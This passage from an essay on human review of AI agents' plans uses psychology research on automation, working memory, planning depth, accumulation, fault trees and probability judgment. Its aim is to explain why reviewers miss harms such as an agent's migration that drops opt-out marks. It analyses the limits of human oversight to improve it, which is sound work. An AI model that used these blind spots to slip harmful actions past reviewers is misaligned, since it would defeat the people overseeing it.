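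Pilots were particularly poor at detecting implementation conflicts. A pilot can notice an impossible descent just by comparing the altitude in the clearance with the altitude on the instruments. An implementation conflict is harder to notice because the pilot has to project what the automated systems will do with the clearance and compare that with what should happen. This projection depends on knowing how those systems behave in their current settings.

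Pilots were most likely to miss a conflict when the automation did more than they expected. Olson (2001) explains in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* that pilots in highly automated cockpits now check particular indications to confirm that the system is doing what they expect, instead of scanning all their instruments. They can notice when the automation does too little because an indication they are looking for is missing. When it does too much, all the indications they are looking for are present, and the extra action may appear somewhere they have no reason to check.

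His example is a late change of runway. A pilot enters the new runway into the flight management computer, which stores the route and guides the aircraft along it. On some aircraft, the computer also deletes the altitude limits the pilot had set for the descent, because they may not suit the new runway. The new runway appears as expected, but pilots often don't check the altitude limits and so miss the deletion.

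The night-time mailing in the shop example is an extra action of this kind. The owner could confirm that every line of the plan had worked and still have no reason to check the mailing program.

Time pressure made detection worse. This fits the explanation based on expectations, since a pilot needs time to work out what the automation will do. It also creates a problem for management by consent, because pilots who are short of time are less keen for automation to ask for their consent and less likely to notice what is wrong when it does. Giving them control over more decisions at such moments may add to their workload without making their consent better informed.

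Olson and Sarter also varied whether pilots saw the clearances as text or as graphics. Olson's 1999 thesis on conflict detection, *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, lists time pressure among the factors that contributed to poor detection, but not the choice between text and graphics. The broader problem was that the automation gave pilots too little feedback about its goals and actions. Even when the necessary information is available, the layout can hide it. Olson's 2001 paper cites a simulator study in which nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened the page with evidence of an error missed it on a cluttered display of similar-looking numbers.

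The thesis also reports that high trust in air traffic control and low trust in the automated systems both contributed to poor detection. The second result is evidence against blaming these misses on too much trust in automation. Pilots who trust the controller may be slower to question a clearance. The effect of distrusting the automation is harder to explain, but perhaps these pilots used it less and were therefore worse at predicting its behaviour. Making people more suspicious of a machine does not by itself help them predict what it will do.

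### What carries over to AI agents

The difference between goal and implementation conflicts applies directly to AI agents. A reviewer who checks only whether an agent has understood the request, as practitioners often did in the study by Felder and colleagues, can catch a goal conflict but not an implementation conflict. The flawed currency plan is an implementation conflict in which the agent does less than expected.

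Agents can also do more than users expect, and they have far more freedom to do so than a flight management computer. Unlike the pilots, the participants in Yan's study did not have to search for the extra phone call, and most still approved it. Showing people an extra action therefore solves only part of the problem, because they may still think it is helpful.

Users of plan mode start from a single recommended plan, as the pilots with the automatic version did. A user who thinks of an alternative and finds one fault in it may return to the agent's plan by default, as the pilots did. If the agent chose its plan for its speed or simplicity, comparing the two plans on those criteria will favour the agent's plan even if its real weakness is something else.

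The default may influence people less in many agent tasks, though. The pilots in Case 3 were already in the air and had to fly some route. One of the sketch-only pilots said he would have preferred to wait for the weather to clear, but that was no longer possible. The shop owner can leave the records in the old database for another week, and a programmer can tell the agent to keep planning. Refusing a plan is usually easier when the person doesn't need a better one ready.

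In other ways, the pilots had an easier task than people who review agents' plans. They were working in their own field and could check the computer's route against separate weather data. Someone who reviews an agent's plan may know little about the subject and often has only the agent's own description. The route planner also treated every forecast as certain, a consistent flaw that regular users could learn to watch for, whereas a language model's mistakes are less predictable. For these reasons, and because it comes from ten pilots, the 60% catch rate in Case 3 is not a sound estimate for people who review agents' plans.

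Newer research with AI tools supports the earlier finding that the timing of a suggestion matters. *Beyond Recommendations* (2024) studied how 32 professional pilots worked with AI support that helped them continuously as they worked towards their own decision. The support let them think more about matters beyond the system's limits, and they decided faster when it was combined with recommendations. In a thesis on AI decision support, Zhang concludes that recommendations can be useful but should come towards the end of the decision process. In plan mode, the recommendation usually comes before the user has thought through how the work should be done.

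## Why is it hard to work out in the head what a plan will cause?

To predict what a plan will cause, a reviewer imagines the first step, works out how it would change the present situation, and then imagines the next step from there. Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues (2026), in *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning*, call this mental simulation. It can go wrong because the reviewer lacks a fact, but people also make mistakes when they have every fact they need.

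Suppose the shop owner knows all about the two databases and the mailing program. Some consequences of the five-line plan are still less direct than others. The most direct is the loss of the "unsubscribed" marks, which happens during the copying. To see that everyone will get the offers, the owner has to combine that loss with a second fact, how the mailing program treats a missing mark. The emails go out long after the agent has finished.

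### How many facts fit in mind at once?

Working memory is the small store in which a person holds and combines information while thinking. The psychologist George Miller estimated that it holds about seven items. *Expanded taxonomies of human memory* reports that Nelson Cowan later revised the figure to about four, and that unrehearsed information fades after 15 to 20 seconds. In *The Magical Mystery Four*, Cowan puts the limit for young adults at three to five meaningful items.

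What counts as one item depends on what a person has already learned. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* describes an experiment in which Chen and Cowan kept participants from silently repeating the words they had to remember. Participants recalled about three chunks, and a pair of words they had learned together took up no more room in memory than a single word. The shop owner may remember "the nightly mailing" as one item, while someone new to the shop would have to remember separately what the program reads, when it runs and what it does with a blank.

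Working out how several things affect each other is harder than remembering them. For *How many variables can humans process?* (2005), Graeme Halford and his colleagues asked people to interpret graphs of statistical interactions. In a two-way interaction, the effect of one variable depends on a second. In a three-way interaction, that dependence changes with a third variable, and so on. They chose these problems because people can't easily split them into smaller ones and have to consider all the variables together. People were significantly slower and less accurate on four-way interactions than on three-way ones, and they did no better than chance on a five-way interaction.

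Participants also became less confident as the problems grew, according to the University of Queensland (2005), where Halford worked, so they seem to have noticed they were struggling. But Halford warned that a worker in this position may simplify the task by leaving out some aspects of it. He thought this most likely under time pressure or when circumstances combine in an unusual way.

The shop's plan is easier to think through than a four-way interaction, because the owner can take it one link at a time and no link involves more than two or three facts. Once they have concluded that the new table has no marks, they can forget how they got there and consider what the mailing program will do.

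The hard part is finding the right facts to combine. If the plan has five lines and six programs use the customer records, there are 30 pairs of lines and programs to check, and perhaps one of them is harmful. Each pair is simple to judge, but the owner can't hold 30 in mind and is unlikely to go through them one by one. An easier check, such as whether each line makes sense by itself, would feel much like a full review.

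Reviewers can't work out the effects of some plans one step at a time. For example, the safe hour for the switch may depend on which programs are running, how many orders are waiting and whether the backup has finished, and how much each one matters may depend on the others. Halford's participants began to fail on problems similar to this.

### Can people imagine two processes at the same time?

People can usually track about four moving objects on a screen, according to *Design guidelines for animated data visualization based on perceptual capacity limits*. They can track fewer in their imagination. Halely Balaban and Tomer Ullman showed online participants an animation of a bouncing ball that vanished in mid-flight and asked them to predict when it would hit the ground. People were fairly good at this with one ball but struggled with two, according to Harvard Gazette's *Researchers uncover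 surprising limit on human imagination* (2025).

The researchers had expected a limit of three or four. They compared participants' answers with two computer models, one that moved both balls at once and one that moved them in turn, and the second matched better. People did slightly better when the two balls moved in tandem, and much better when both stayed visible until they landed. Offering more money for correct answers made little difference, so the participants were probably not just saving effort.

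On the night of the shop's switch, the agent moves the records while the mailing program runs on its own schedule. An owner reading the five-line plan naturally follows the records. To find the fault, they would have to go through the night again, this time following the mailing program, and remember where the records are at two o'clock.

The experiment suggests that people may not notice this limit in themselves. "People feel like they should be able to move more than one," Ullman said. The experiment does not show how many processes a reviewer of plans can handle, because catching an imaginary ball requires exact timing, whereas the owner can reason in words or write out a timetable.

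### How far ahead do people look?

Researchers often represent planning as a decision tree, which branches wherever events could go more than one way. With K options at each of N steps, the tree contains K^N sequences. In plan review the agent has already chosen the steps, but each step can still turn out differently from what the text suggests. If each of the five lines in the shop's plan could have three outcomes, the plan could unfold in 3^5 = 243 ways. Nobody considers all of them, so it matters which ones people leave out.

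In *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012) studied this with 46 volunteers, who moved between six boxes on a screen by pressing one of two buttons. Each move brought a gain or a loss, and the volunteers had to plan sequences of two to eight moves. The largest gain, 140, came after the largest loss, which was 140, 100 or 70 depending on the group. When the loss was 140, a sequence that avoided it was always just as good. When it was 70, avoiding it often meant giving up a larger gain.

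People tended to stop thinking about a sequence as soon as they came to a large loss. The researchers call this pruning. People did it just as readily when the loss was 70, although that was where it lost them the most. The researchers inferred this by fitting models to the choices. A model in which people always looked ahead to the end matched 77% of choices. A model in which they could stop early, especially after a large loss, and also favored boxes that had given high rewards before matched 91%. The volunteers weighed losses about 1.4 times as heavily as gains, but that did not account for the pruning.

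Volunteers could overcome the habit when the sequence was short. With three moves to plan, they accepted the large loss to reach the gain that followed. They tended to avoid the same three moves when those came at the end of a five-move sequence.

Pruning is more likely to make a reviewer reject a good plan than approve a bad one. It does not explain why an owner would approve the shop's plan, since none of the plan's lines looks like a loss. But suppose the agent had proposed switching off all the shop's programs for two days during the move. The owner might think of two days without offers to customers and stop there, before considering that the shutdown would keep programs from acting on incomplete records. The pilots who dropped the western route because of its turbulence may have reasoned similarly.

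In the model, people also sometimes stop thinking ahead when nothing bad has happened, and the chance that they have stopped grows with each step. Someone who continues after each step 80% of the time will reach a consequence five steps away only about a third of the time (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33).

People look further ahead with practice. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) used a game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a four-by-nine board, and the first to get four in a row wins. The researchers estimated how far ahead players looked by fitting a model that scores positions by simple features, such as three pieces in a row, and searches the most promising continuations. The model also predicted players' response times and eye movements better than chance, which is some evidence that it captures how they think.

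Thirty people played five sessions of the game. Their estimated planning depth grew by about a quarter of a move per session, or one move over the study. Their playing strength rose by 90 points on the Elo scale, which chess players also use. A player rated 90 points above an opponent can expect to score about 63% of the points available in their games. The researchers attribute 36 of the 90 Elo points to deeper planning and 46 to fewer lapses of attention, in which a player overlooks a feature of the board. Planning depth also increased and lapses became rarer among 1,000 users of a mobile version of the game.

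According to the model, players plan four to six moves ahead, more than they reported themselves and more than earlier studies found. But the model plans only the first few moves in any detail.

In another experiment, players had 5, 10 or 20 seconds for each move. With more time they looked further ahead but did not play better, apparently because they also overlooked more features. Even 20 seconds is very short, so having more time may still help a reviewer. But the result shows that looking further ahead doesn't help someone who has overlooked something at the start. The shop's owner could follow the plan through to day 30, when the old database is deleted, and still fail to foresee the mailing because they never thought about the missing field.

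People can also look further ahead than these depths when a problem requires it. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* reports that, in gem-collecting puzzles that required planning between one and eight moves ahead, people's first attempts best matched a planner that looked exactly as far ahead as each puzzle required. But a reviewer may have no sign that a plan requires looking further, because its consequences can continue long after its last line. The shop's plan, for example, ends with a backup, which can seem like a good place to stop thinking ahead. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* suggests that people who are new to a situation rely on quick, shallow simulation.

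### Why do people misjudge things that build up?

Many plans change how fast something grows or shrinks, such as a bank balance, a queue or a list of complaints. A quantity of this kind is called a stock, and the rates at which it fills and drains are its flows. The relation between them is simple:

stock now = stock a moment ago + inflow − outflow

In *Why don't well-educated adults understand accumulation?*, Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman (2008) showed people how many customers entered and left a department store each minute. They asked in which minute the store held the most people and in which the fewest. The first three columns below are from one version of the problem. The last two show the solution, assuming 20 people were in the store at the start.

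| Minute | Entering | Leaving | Change | In the store |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 8 | +1 | 21 |
| 2 | 10 | 5 | +5 | 26 |
| 3 | 9 | 8 | +1 | 27 |
| 4 | 14 | 12 | +2 | 29 |
| 5 | 9 | 8 | +1 | 30 |
| 6 | 9 | 7 | +2 | 32 |
| 7 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 32 |
| 8 | 7 | 9 | −2 | 30 |
| 9 | 4 | 13 | −9 | 21 |
| 10 | 7 | 11 | −4 | 17 |
| 11 | 10 | 15 | −5 | 12 |
| 12 | 8 | 12 | −4 | 8 |

The store is fullest at the end of minutes 6 and 7, just before more people start leaving than entering. It is emptiest at the end of minute 12, because it loses 24 people after the peak, more than the 12 it gained before. Both answers are the same for any starting number of people.

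The store empties fastest in minute 9, but at the end of that minute it still holds 21 people, one more than at the start. Picking minute 9 for the fewest people is therefore a mistake, though a tempting one, and so is picking minute 2 for the most because the store fills fastest then. Cronin and colleagues call this mistake the correlation heuristic, meaning that people expect a stock to follow the same pattern as its flows.

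Among graduate students at MIT who saw this problem, 56% correctly said when the store was fullest and 46% when it was emptiest. In a 30-minute version with 173 students, all of whom had studied calculus, only 44% and 31% answered these questions correctly, although about 95% could read off the busiest minutes for entering and leaving.

The researchers then tested several possible explanations for the poor results. Familiar settings such as a bathtub did not help. Motivation did not help either. In one experiment, undergraduates could leave a session of up to an hour as soon as they had every answer right, yet only 16% and 13% got the two questions right at the first attempt. Many expressed disbelief when they learned that their answers were wrong, and some had still not solved the problem when the hour was up. The researchers also tried a very small problem, in which ten people enter an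 empty store every minute and five leave. The store holds 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 people after successive minutes, but 18 of 37 undergraduates got this wrong, and most of those wrote "5" for every minute.

*Stock-flow failure can be explained by task format* argues that the way these problems are presented may hide what people understand. Cronin and colleagues had tried line graphs, bar graphs, tables and plain text, and students given tables or text did no better than those given graphs. But all four formats showed the flows minute by minute, so another format might help more. The failure is at least easy to reproduce, and *Does Analytical Thinking Improve Understanding of Accumulation?* reports it again among 400 participants.

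The format did change the type of mistake. With line graphs, people who got it wrong often chose the minute when the store filled fastest. With tables and text, about half or more of those who got it wrong said that the answer could not be determined. This is mildly encouraging because most plans are text, and a reviewer who thinks they can't tell may at least ask questions.

The damage from the shop's plan also builds up. Suppose nobody finds the fault for a week. Every day, 40 more customers click "unsubscribe", but the new table has nowhere to store their requests. The number of people who receive unwanted mail rises from 900 on the first night to 1,140 on the seventh, and by then the shop has sent 7,140 unwanted emails. The owner might still think the problem is not getting worse, because the number of new requests is the same each day.

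### What happens when effects come late?

Delays make projection harder still, because a person has to remember actions that have not yet had any visible effect. Sterman (1987), in *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, studied this with the beer distribution game. Players manage stocks of beer in a simulated supply chain and try to keep total costs down, but goods arrive some time after they order them. Sterman proposed that people choose their orders roughly like this:

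orders = expected sales + a × (desired stock − actual stock) + b × (desired goods on order − actual goods on order)

The numbers a and b indicate how strongly a player reacts to each gap. The rule explained players' orders well and showed that players did not properly account for goods they had already ordered, as if b were close to zero. Sterman compares this to a diner who orders another meal every time the waiter passes because they are still hungry and the first has not arrived.

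For example, a shop has 60 crates in stock and wants 100. It sells 10 a week, waits three weeks for each delivery and already has 10 crates due in each of those weeks. If the manager ignores what is on order and tries to close the whole gap at once, they will order 50 crates three weeks in a row, each time 40 to close the gap and 10 to replace that week's sales. By the time all of them have arrived, the stock has climbed to 180. The manager then orders nothing while the surplus sells, which leads to the next shortage.

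Sterman's players produced large swings of this kind, and most blamed outside events for fluctuations they had caused themselves. Croson and Donohue (2006), in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, told all players how customer demand was distributed and removed the usual operational causes of the swings. The swings still occurred, so uncertainty about customer demand is not their only cause.

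Blaming the wrong thing also keeps people from learning. The morning after the switch, the shop owner finds angry replies in the inbox. The agent finished hours ago without an error, so the mailing program seems to be at fault. If the owner accepts that explanation, they will review the next plan the same way.

Beer-game players make a new decision every round, while a reviewer usually approves a plan once. The results therefore apply most directly when a plan starts a continuing process, such as automatic reordering, or when a user approves one repair after another before the first has taken effect.

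### When can experience replace simulation?

People don't have to simulate every plan from the beginning. A database administrator who has moved many sets of records may look at line 1 and immediately ask which fields are missing, without thinking about emails. As *Searching for answers* (2023) notes, psychologists still debate whether expertise comes mostly from recognising patterns or from looking ahead.

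Kuperwajs and colleagues describe both as ways of choosing an action. Simulation is slow and takes effort, but it works in situations a person has never met. Going by how similar actions turned out before is faster but requires that experience. People may also combine the two by simulating a few steps and then judging the resulting situation from experience. The administrator would then only have to think as far as "the programs will read a table with a missing field" to know that something could go wrong.

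This works only if the reviewer has seen similar plans before and learned how they turned out soon enough to connect the result with the plan. Players of four-in-a-row get that information at the end of every game. Practice can help even when results are delayed. Fu and Gonzalez found that people who played the beer game repeatedly improved significantly. That conflicts with earlier findings, and Cronin and colleagues describe learning in such systems as often slow and weak, even with repeated trials and unlimited time. A shop owner who changes databases once in ten years gets hardly any practice, and someone who approves plans all day may never learn how they turned out.

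Experience can also falsely reassure a reviewer when a plan resembles many that went well. Suppose the new table did include the "unsubscribed" field, but the agent stored the marks as "1" where the old table had "yes", and the mailing program skips only customers marked "yes". The administrator would compare the two lists of fields, find nothing missing and approve the plan. To catch this fault, they would have to follow one customer's record through the night and work out how the mailing program would handle it.

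## What does a short description leave out, and why do readers not miss it?

A short description may lack the information a reviewer needs, and the reviewer may not notice that anything is missing. For example, if a plan gives only the names of the fields, a reviewer can't tell from the text that the agent will store the opt-out marks in a form the mailing program doesn't recognise, however far ahead they think. Adding detail can supply the missing information, but it can also make a plan look more likely to succeed than it is.

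### When a safe plan and a harmful plan read the same

Suppose an agent proposes the same five-line plan to two shops. In one shop, the old table has an "unsubscribed" field, and the plan leads to the unwanted mailing. In the other, a separate program keeps the list of people who have opted out, and the plan is harmless. Someone who sees only the text can't tell the two cases apart, so on average they will stop the same share of safe plans as of harmful ones. Their d′ is therefore zero, however much time or effort they spend.

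Knowledge from outside the text can help. An owner who remembers the field in their own table can tell which of the two situations they are in. An administrator who has seen many such moves go wrong has reason to be careful with all of them, but still can't tell which ones are harmful.

The reader can also ask. Suppose that 2% of the plans with this description are harmful, that carrying out a harmful plan costs 100 and that asking for more detail costs 1. Approving without asking then has an expected cost of

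0.02 × 100 = 2

Asking a question counts as a loss of 1. If the answer would reveal the harm, and refusing a harmful plan adds no further loss, asking is the better choice. Over 100 such plans, the reader would lose 100 by asking about every plan, instead of about 200 from harm. Refusing all of them would also prevent the harm, but the reader would give up 98 useful plans.

Not every question is good enough. In general, asking is worthwhile when

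chance of harm × cost of harm × chance that the answer reveals the harm > cost of asking

With the numbers above, the answer must reveal the harm more than half the time. Asking "Is this plan safe?" may not achieve that, because an agent that overlooked the field would probably answer yes. Asking "Which fields of the old table are missing from the new one?" would reveal a missing field almost every time, but it would not reveal a mark stored in the wrong form.

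The reader also needs a rough idea of how often plans like this are harmful. Even if a question would always reveal the harm, asking it is worthwhile only if more than 1% of such plans are harmful. A reader who thinks the figure is 0.5% will approve the plan without asking. People tend to underestimate what a description leaves out, so their estimate may be too low.

### Missing branches in a list of faults

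A fault tree is a diagram that groups the ways something can go wrong into branches. In *Fault Trees* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein tested whether people notice when branches are missing. They showed college students a tree for a car that fails to start and asked how many of every 100 failures each branch accounts for. The full tree had six named branches and a seventh for "all other problems". Some students saw it with three of the named branches removed.

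The failures that belonged to the missing branches should have moved to "all other problems". Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, give the results, along with those of car mechanics who did the same task:

| Who judged | Branches removed | Share given to "all other problems" | Share needed to cover the missing branches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93 students | None | 7.8% | |
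| 29 students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| 13 mechanics | None | 6.0% | |
| 16 mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The last column is the total that people who saw the full tree assigned to the removed branches and to "all other problems". The two groups of students made only 16% and 28% of the necessary adjustment. Mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience, made about 41%. Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive as lay people. That seems a little harsh given these figures, though the groups were small and even the mechanics made less than half of the adjustment.

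Students shifted most of the missing share to the branches they could still see. They blamed the battery for 26% of failures when they saw the full tree and 43% when they saw the first shortened tree. In a follow-up study, people who saw a shortened tree also thought the car was less likely to fail to start.

These participants had more help than most reviewers of plans. They had read in the instructions that the named categories probably didn't cover everything, and their answer sheet had a line for whatever was missing. A five-line plan usually has no line for the effects it leaves out.

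The error is large enough to change a decision. Students who saw the first shortened tree gave "all other problems" about 30% of the share it should have had. A reviewer who underestimated hidden harm to the same degree would judge a 2% risk to be 0.6%. With the costs above, they would approve the plan when they should have asked. Nobody has measured whether reviewers of agents' plans underestimate hidden harm by that much.

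Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, found that people underestimated the "all other problems" branch mainly because of availability. People judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, and "all other problems" brings few to mind. Ambiguity added to the error when it was unclear which branch a problem belonged to. The study also varied the story behind the tree to test whether participants trusted whoever drew it to have included the main problems. Participants had clear expectations of what a credible tree should contain, but these did not explain any of the underestimation.

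*Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000) reports that people who knew more about the subject were less biased by a shortened tree but still did not adjust enough. In the same paper, people who had to name many causes found it hard, apparently concluded that other causes must be rare, and gave "all other problems" a lower share than people who had to name only a few. The people who relied on this feeling of difficulty were those who knew little about the subject. A shop owner who struggles to name ten things that could go wrong with a database may decide that there isn't much to worry about.

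### What happens when someone lists the cases

If people forget what a general description covers, naming the particular cases should change their judgement. This is called unpacking, and Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, built a theory of probability judgement around it. According to the theory, people judge descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. Each description has some amount of support, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability that A is true rather than B is

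P(A, B) = s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)]

where s(A) and s(B) are the support for each description. If A covers several separate cases, listing them gives at least as much support as the general description does:

s(A) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂) + …

For example, let A be "the move goes wrong", with a support of 1, and let B be "the move goes well", with a support of 9. The owner puts the chance of trouble at 1/10, or 10%. Then someone replaces A with "the agent loses records, drops a field or breaks a program that reads the table". If these cases have supports of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5, the total is 2 and the judged chance of trouble rises to 2/11, or 18%, even though the plan is no more dangerous than before.

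Unpacking B instead lowers the judged chance of trouble. Suppose B becomes "the move goes well at once, after a short delay or after a second attempt", and its support rises from 9 to 12. With A's support still at 1, that chance falls to 1/13, or about 8%.

The abstract of *Support Theory* reports that experiments confirmed both effects. It also reports that listing cases has a weaker effect when people judge frequencies, such as how many of 100 moves will go wrong, than when they judge the probability of a single event. The fault-tree study partly fits the theory. Fischhoff and colleagues found that splitting a branch in two made it seem more important, but adding more detail to the tree had only small effects.

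The theory describes how judgements change, not which judgement is correct. Listing cases can correct an underestimate, but it can also make a remote danger seem more likely than it is. Slovic and colleagues cite the debate over recombinant DNA, in which scientists combine genetic material from different organisms. Researchers publicly raised some hypothetical risks, and in many of the discussions that followed, people forgot that the risks were hypothetical. A reviewer who reads a list of alarming possibilities may stop more plans, both harmful and harmless, which raises the false alarm rate along with the catch rate. A listed case is most useful when the reviewer can check it, as the owner can check for a missing field.

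Attempts to repeat a related finding, partition dependence, have had mixed results. Partition dependence means that people's estimates change with the number of categories a question brings to mind. Someone asked whether Sunday will be the hottest day of next week may start from one chance in two or one in seven, depending on the wording. *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty* (Ding and Feldman, 2025) repeated a well-known study of this with 603 Americans. According to PCI RR, the organisation that reviewed the work, some of the effects had the same direction as the original but a different size, and two were not distinguishable from zero. This is a reason not to expect a fixed gain from rewording a question, although the study did not test support theory itself.

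### Knowing what a thing does and knowing how it works

Readers may also fail to notice gaps because they overestimate how well they understand what the plan will change. Rozenblit and Keil (2002) called this the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure, in which participants learned to use a seven-point scale and rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as a zipper or a can opener. They then wrote step-by-step causal explanations of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism and read an expert's explanation. When they rated their understanding again, the ratings were lower.

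People overestimated their understanding of causal mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. This matters for plan review because a plan reads like a procedure. The shop owner may be right about how well they understand the five lines but still overestimate how well they understand the programs those lines affect.

The illusion probably arises partly because people mistake knowing what a device does for knowing how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that everyday language blurs the two. Someone who asks "How does this work?" while trying to connect a phone to a speaker wants instructions, not an account of radio waves. Similarly, the shop owner may feel it is enough to know that the mailing program sends offers to customers every night, without knowing how it treats a record that has no mark.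 *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may also feel they know whatever they could easily look up or ask an AI, and predicts that such illusions will grow as answers become easier to get.

Later research gives reasons to doubt that having reviewers explain how a plan works before they approve it would lead them to the right gap in their understanding. In *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023) asked people to explain one thing and then re-rate their understanding of several others. After trying to explain one device, people also gave lower ratings to devices they had not explained. In another experiment, the effect extended across subjects as different as zippers, snow and trade with China. Trying to explain something seems to have made people more modest in general, so a lower rating does not mean that they had found a particular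 gap in their knowledge.

Explaining doesn't account for the whole drop in ratings. In the second experiment, participants who only copied out a description of a room between the two ratings also lowered their ratings, by about half as much as those who explained something. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011), in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, also objected that people may be rating different things before and after they explain. Meyers and colleagues addressed a version of this objection by telling participants from the start that understanding meant being able to give the causal chain. Ratings still fell, so the illusion is probably real but smaller than a simple before-and-after comparison suggests.

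### How detail makes a plan more convincing

A longer plan can supply missing facts, but it can also win approval for the wrong reason. The probability that two things both happen can never be higher than the probability that one of them does:

P(A and B) ≤ P(B)

People often break this rule when A looks like a good cause of B. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested this in July 1982 on 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and gave an average of 0.14%. The other group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations that year. Their average was 0.47%, more than three times as high, even though the suspension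 could also have happened without an invasion.

Each forecaster saw only one version, so none contradicted themselves. Reviewers also usually see only one description of a plan, so they have no plainer version to compare it with.

The link between cause and effect seems to produce much of the error. In another problem, students read about a Mr F., chosen at random from a health survey, and 58% thought he was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than just to have had a heart attack. When the question combined Mr F.'s heart attack with the age of an unrelated Mr G., only 29% made the mistake. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it natural to judge how likely the effect is once the cause has happened, and that this higher figure raises their estimate for both together.

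A plan consists largely of such links, with each step making the next one possible. If a plan has ten steps, each works 95% of the time and they fail independently of each other, the chance that all ten work is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

Each step would have to work about 99.5% of the time for the whole plan to work 95% of the time. Real steps are often not independent. If every failure has the same cause, such as a wrong password, all ten steps may succeed or fail together, and the overall chance could be as high as 95%. In the worst case, where no two steps ever fail in the same run, it would be 50%. An agent that notices a failed step and repeats it will also do better than 60%.

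Ten plausible steps make a convincing story, and that is the danger of writing them down, not any added risk in the plan, since the agent has to carry them out whether or not the reader sees them. Tversky and Kahneman warn that judging by scenarios makes an outcome that comes from a series of likely steps, such as a plan's success, seem more likely than an equally probable outcome that can come about in many unlikely ways, such as its failure.

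Listing a plan's specific risks and adding detail to its success story push a reviewer's judgement in different directions. The plan can fail in any of several ways. The agent may, for example, lose records, drop a field or break a program. Each case that comes to mind makes failure seem more likely, and the overall chance of failure does depend on all of them. Success as described requires every step to go right, so each further condition can only lower its probability or leave it unchanged. Yet a well-chosen step makes the story easier to picture, and people may then find it more believable. A typical plan spells out how the work will succeed but not how it could fail, so the reader considers the failures only as a general risk, if at all.

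Some detail should raise a reviewer's confidence. A list of every field in both tables, for example, lets the owner see whether one is missing. But if the agent adds that it will switch over "after closing time, when no orders are coming in, so that customers notice nothing", the plan sounds more careful while the owner learns nothing about who will get the mailing. Descriptions can also be wrong about what the agent will do, a separate problem covered in a later section.

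The way a question is asked can affect how often people make the conjunction error. In one version of the health survey, 65% of students gave a higher percentage for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for men who had had a heart attack. The figure fell to 31% when students first had to estimate how many of the men were over 55, to 25% when the question asked for numbers out of 100 men instead of percentages, and to 11% with both changes. These changes presumably helped people picture one group inside the other. But Chandrashekar (2021), in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, repeated a later study of the effect and concluded that asking for frequencies does not remove the error where it occurs. Tversky and Kahneman acknowledge that they designed their problems to produce the error, so their figures don't show how often people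 make it in ordinary life.

### Learning about rare harm from experience

Plan descriptions rarely include the chance that the plan will do harm. Reviewers mostly estimate it from how earlier plans turned out, and people treat a rare event differently when they learn about it from past outcomes instead of reading its probability. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues gave 100 students choices between two options that paid or cost small amounts of money. Half of the students read the amounts and probabilities. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons and could press each as often as they liked to see what it produced before making one choice that counted.

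One problem offered a certain loss of 3 points or a 10% chance of losing 32. The certain loss was slightly better on average. Of the students who read the description, 36% chose the gamble, compared with 72% of those who learned by pressing the buttons. In all six problems, people who learned from experience chose as if rare events mattered less than they should, although in one problem the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant.

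The students had drawn small samples, typically about 15 presses across both buttons. Someone who presses a button seven times has a 48% chance of never seeing an outcome that comes up 10% of the time. In the problem with the loss of 32, 12 students saw that loss less often than its probability implied, and all 12 chose the gamble. Only 6 of the other 13 did. Recent results also influenced choices more than earlier ones. The second half of a student's presses predicted 75% of the final choices, while the first half predicted 59%.

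The same arithmetic applies to someone who approves plans regularly. If 2% of plans are harmful, about 55% of users who approve 30 plans (0.98³⁰) will have approved no harmful ones. That record would seem to them a good reason to stop asking questions.

Researchers disagree about how much of the effect is psychological. *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* (Barron and Ursino, 2013) discusses Fox and Hadar's suggestion that it comes from sampling error, since people who have seen few outcomes have often not seen the rare one. Barron and Ursino argue that people underweight rare events more than sampling error can explain. If Fox and Hadar are right, telling reviewers how often similar plans have caused harm should correct much of the mistake. But reviewers who have seen a representative share of harmful plans may still give them too little weight if the underweighting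 goes beyond sampling error.

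## What must a reviewer know and remember?

A reviewer who knows how often similar plans do harm can tell when to be careful, but not what to look for. To find the fault in a particular plan, the reviewer has to remember the facts that the description leaves out, or ask the right question to get them.

### Which fact would have revealed the mailing?

Four kinds of knowledge could have helped with the shop's plan:

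| Kind of knowledge | Example from the shop | Who probably has it |
|---|---|---|
| The subject in general | Copying records into a table with fewer fields loses data | A database administrator |
| This system and its history | The mailing program reads the customers table and treats a missing mark as permission | Whoever set up the mailing program |
| The purpose of the request | The move should change where the records are, not who gets mail | The owner |
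| Past failures | An earlier change led the shop to email people who had opted out | Whoever answered the complaints |

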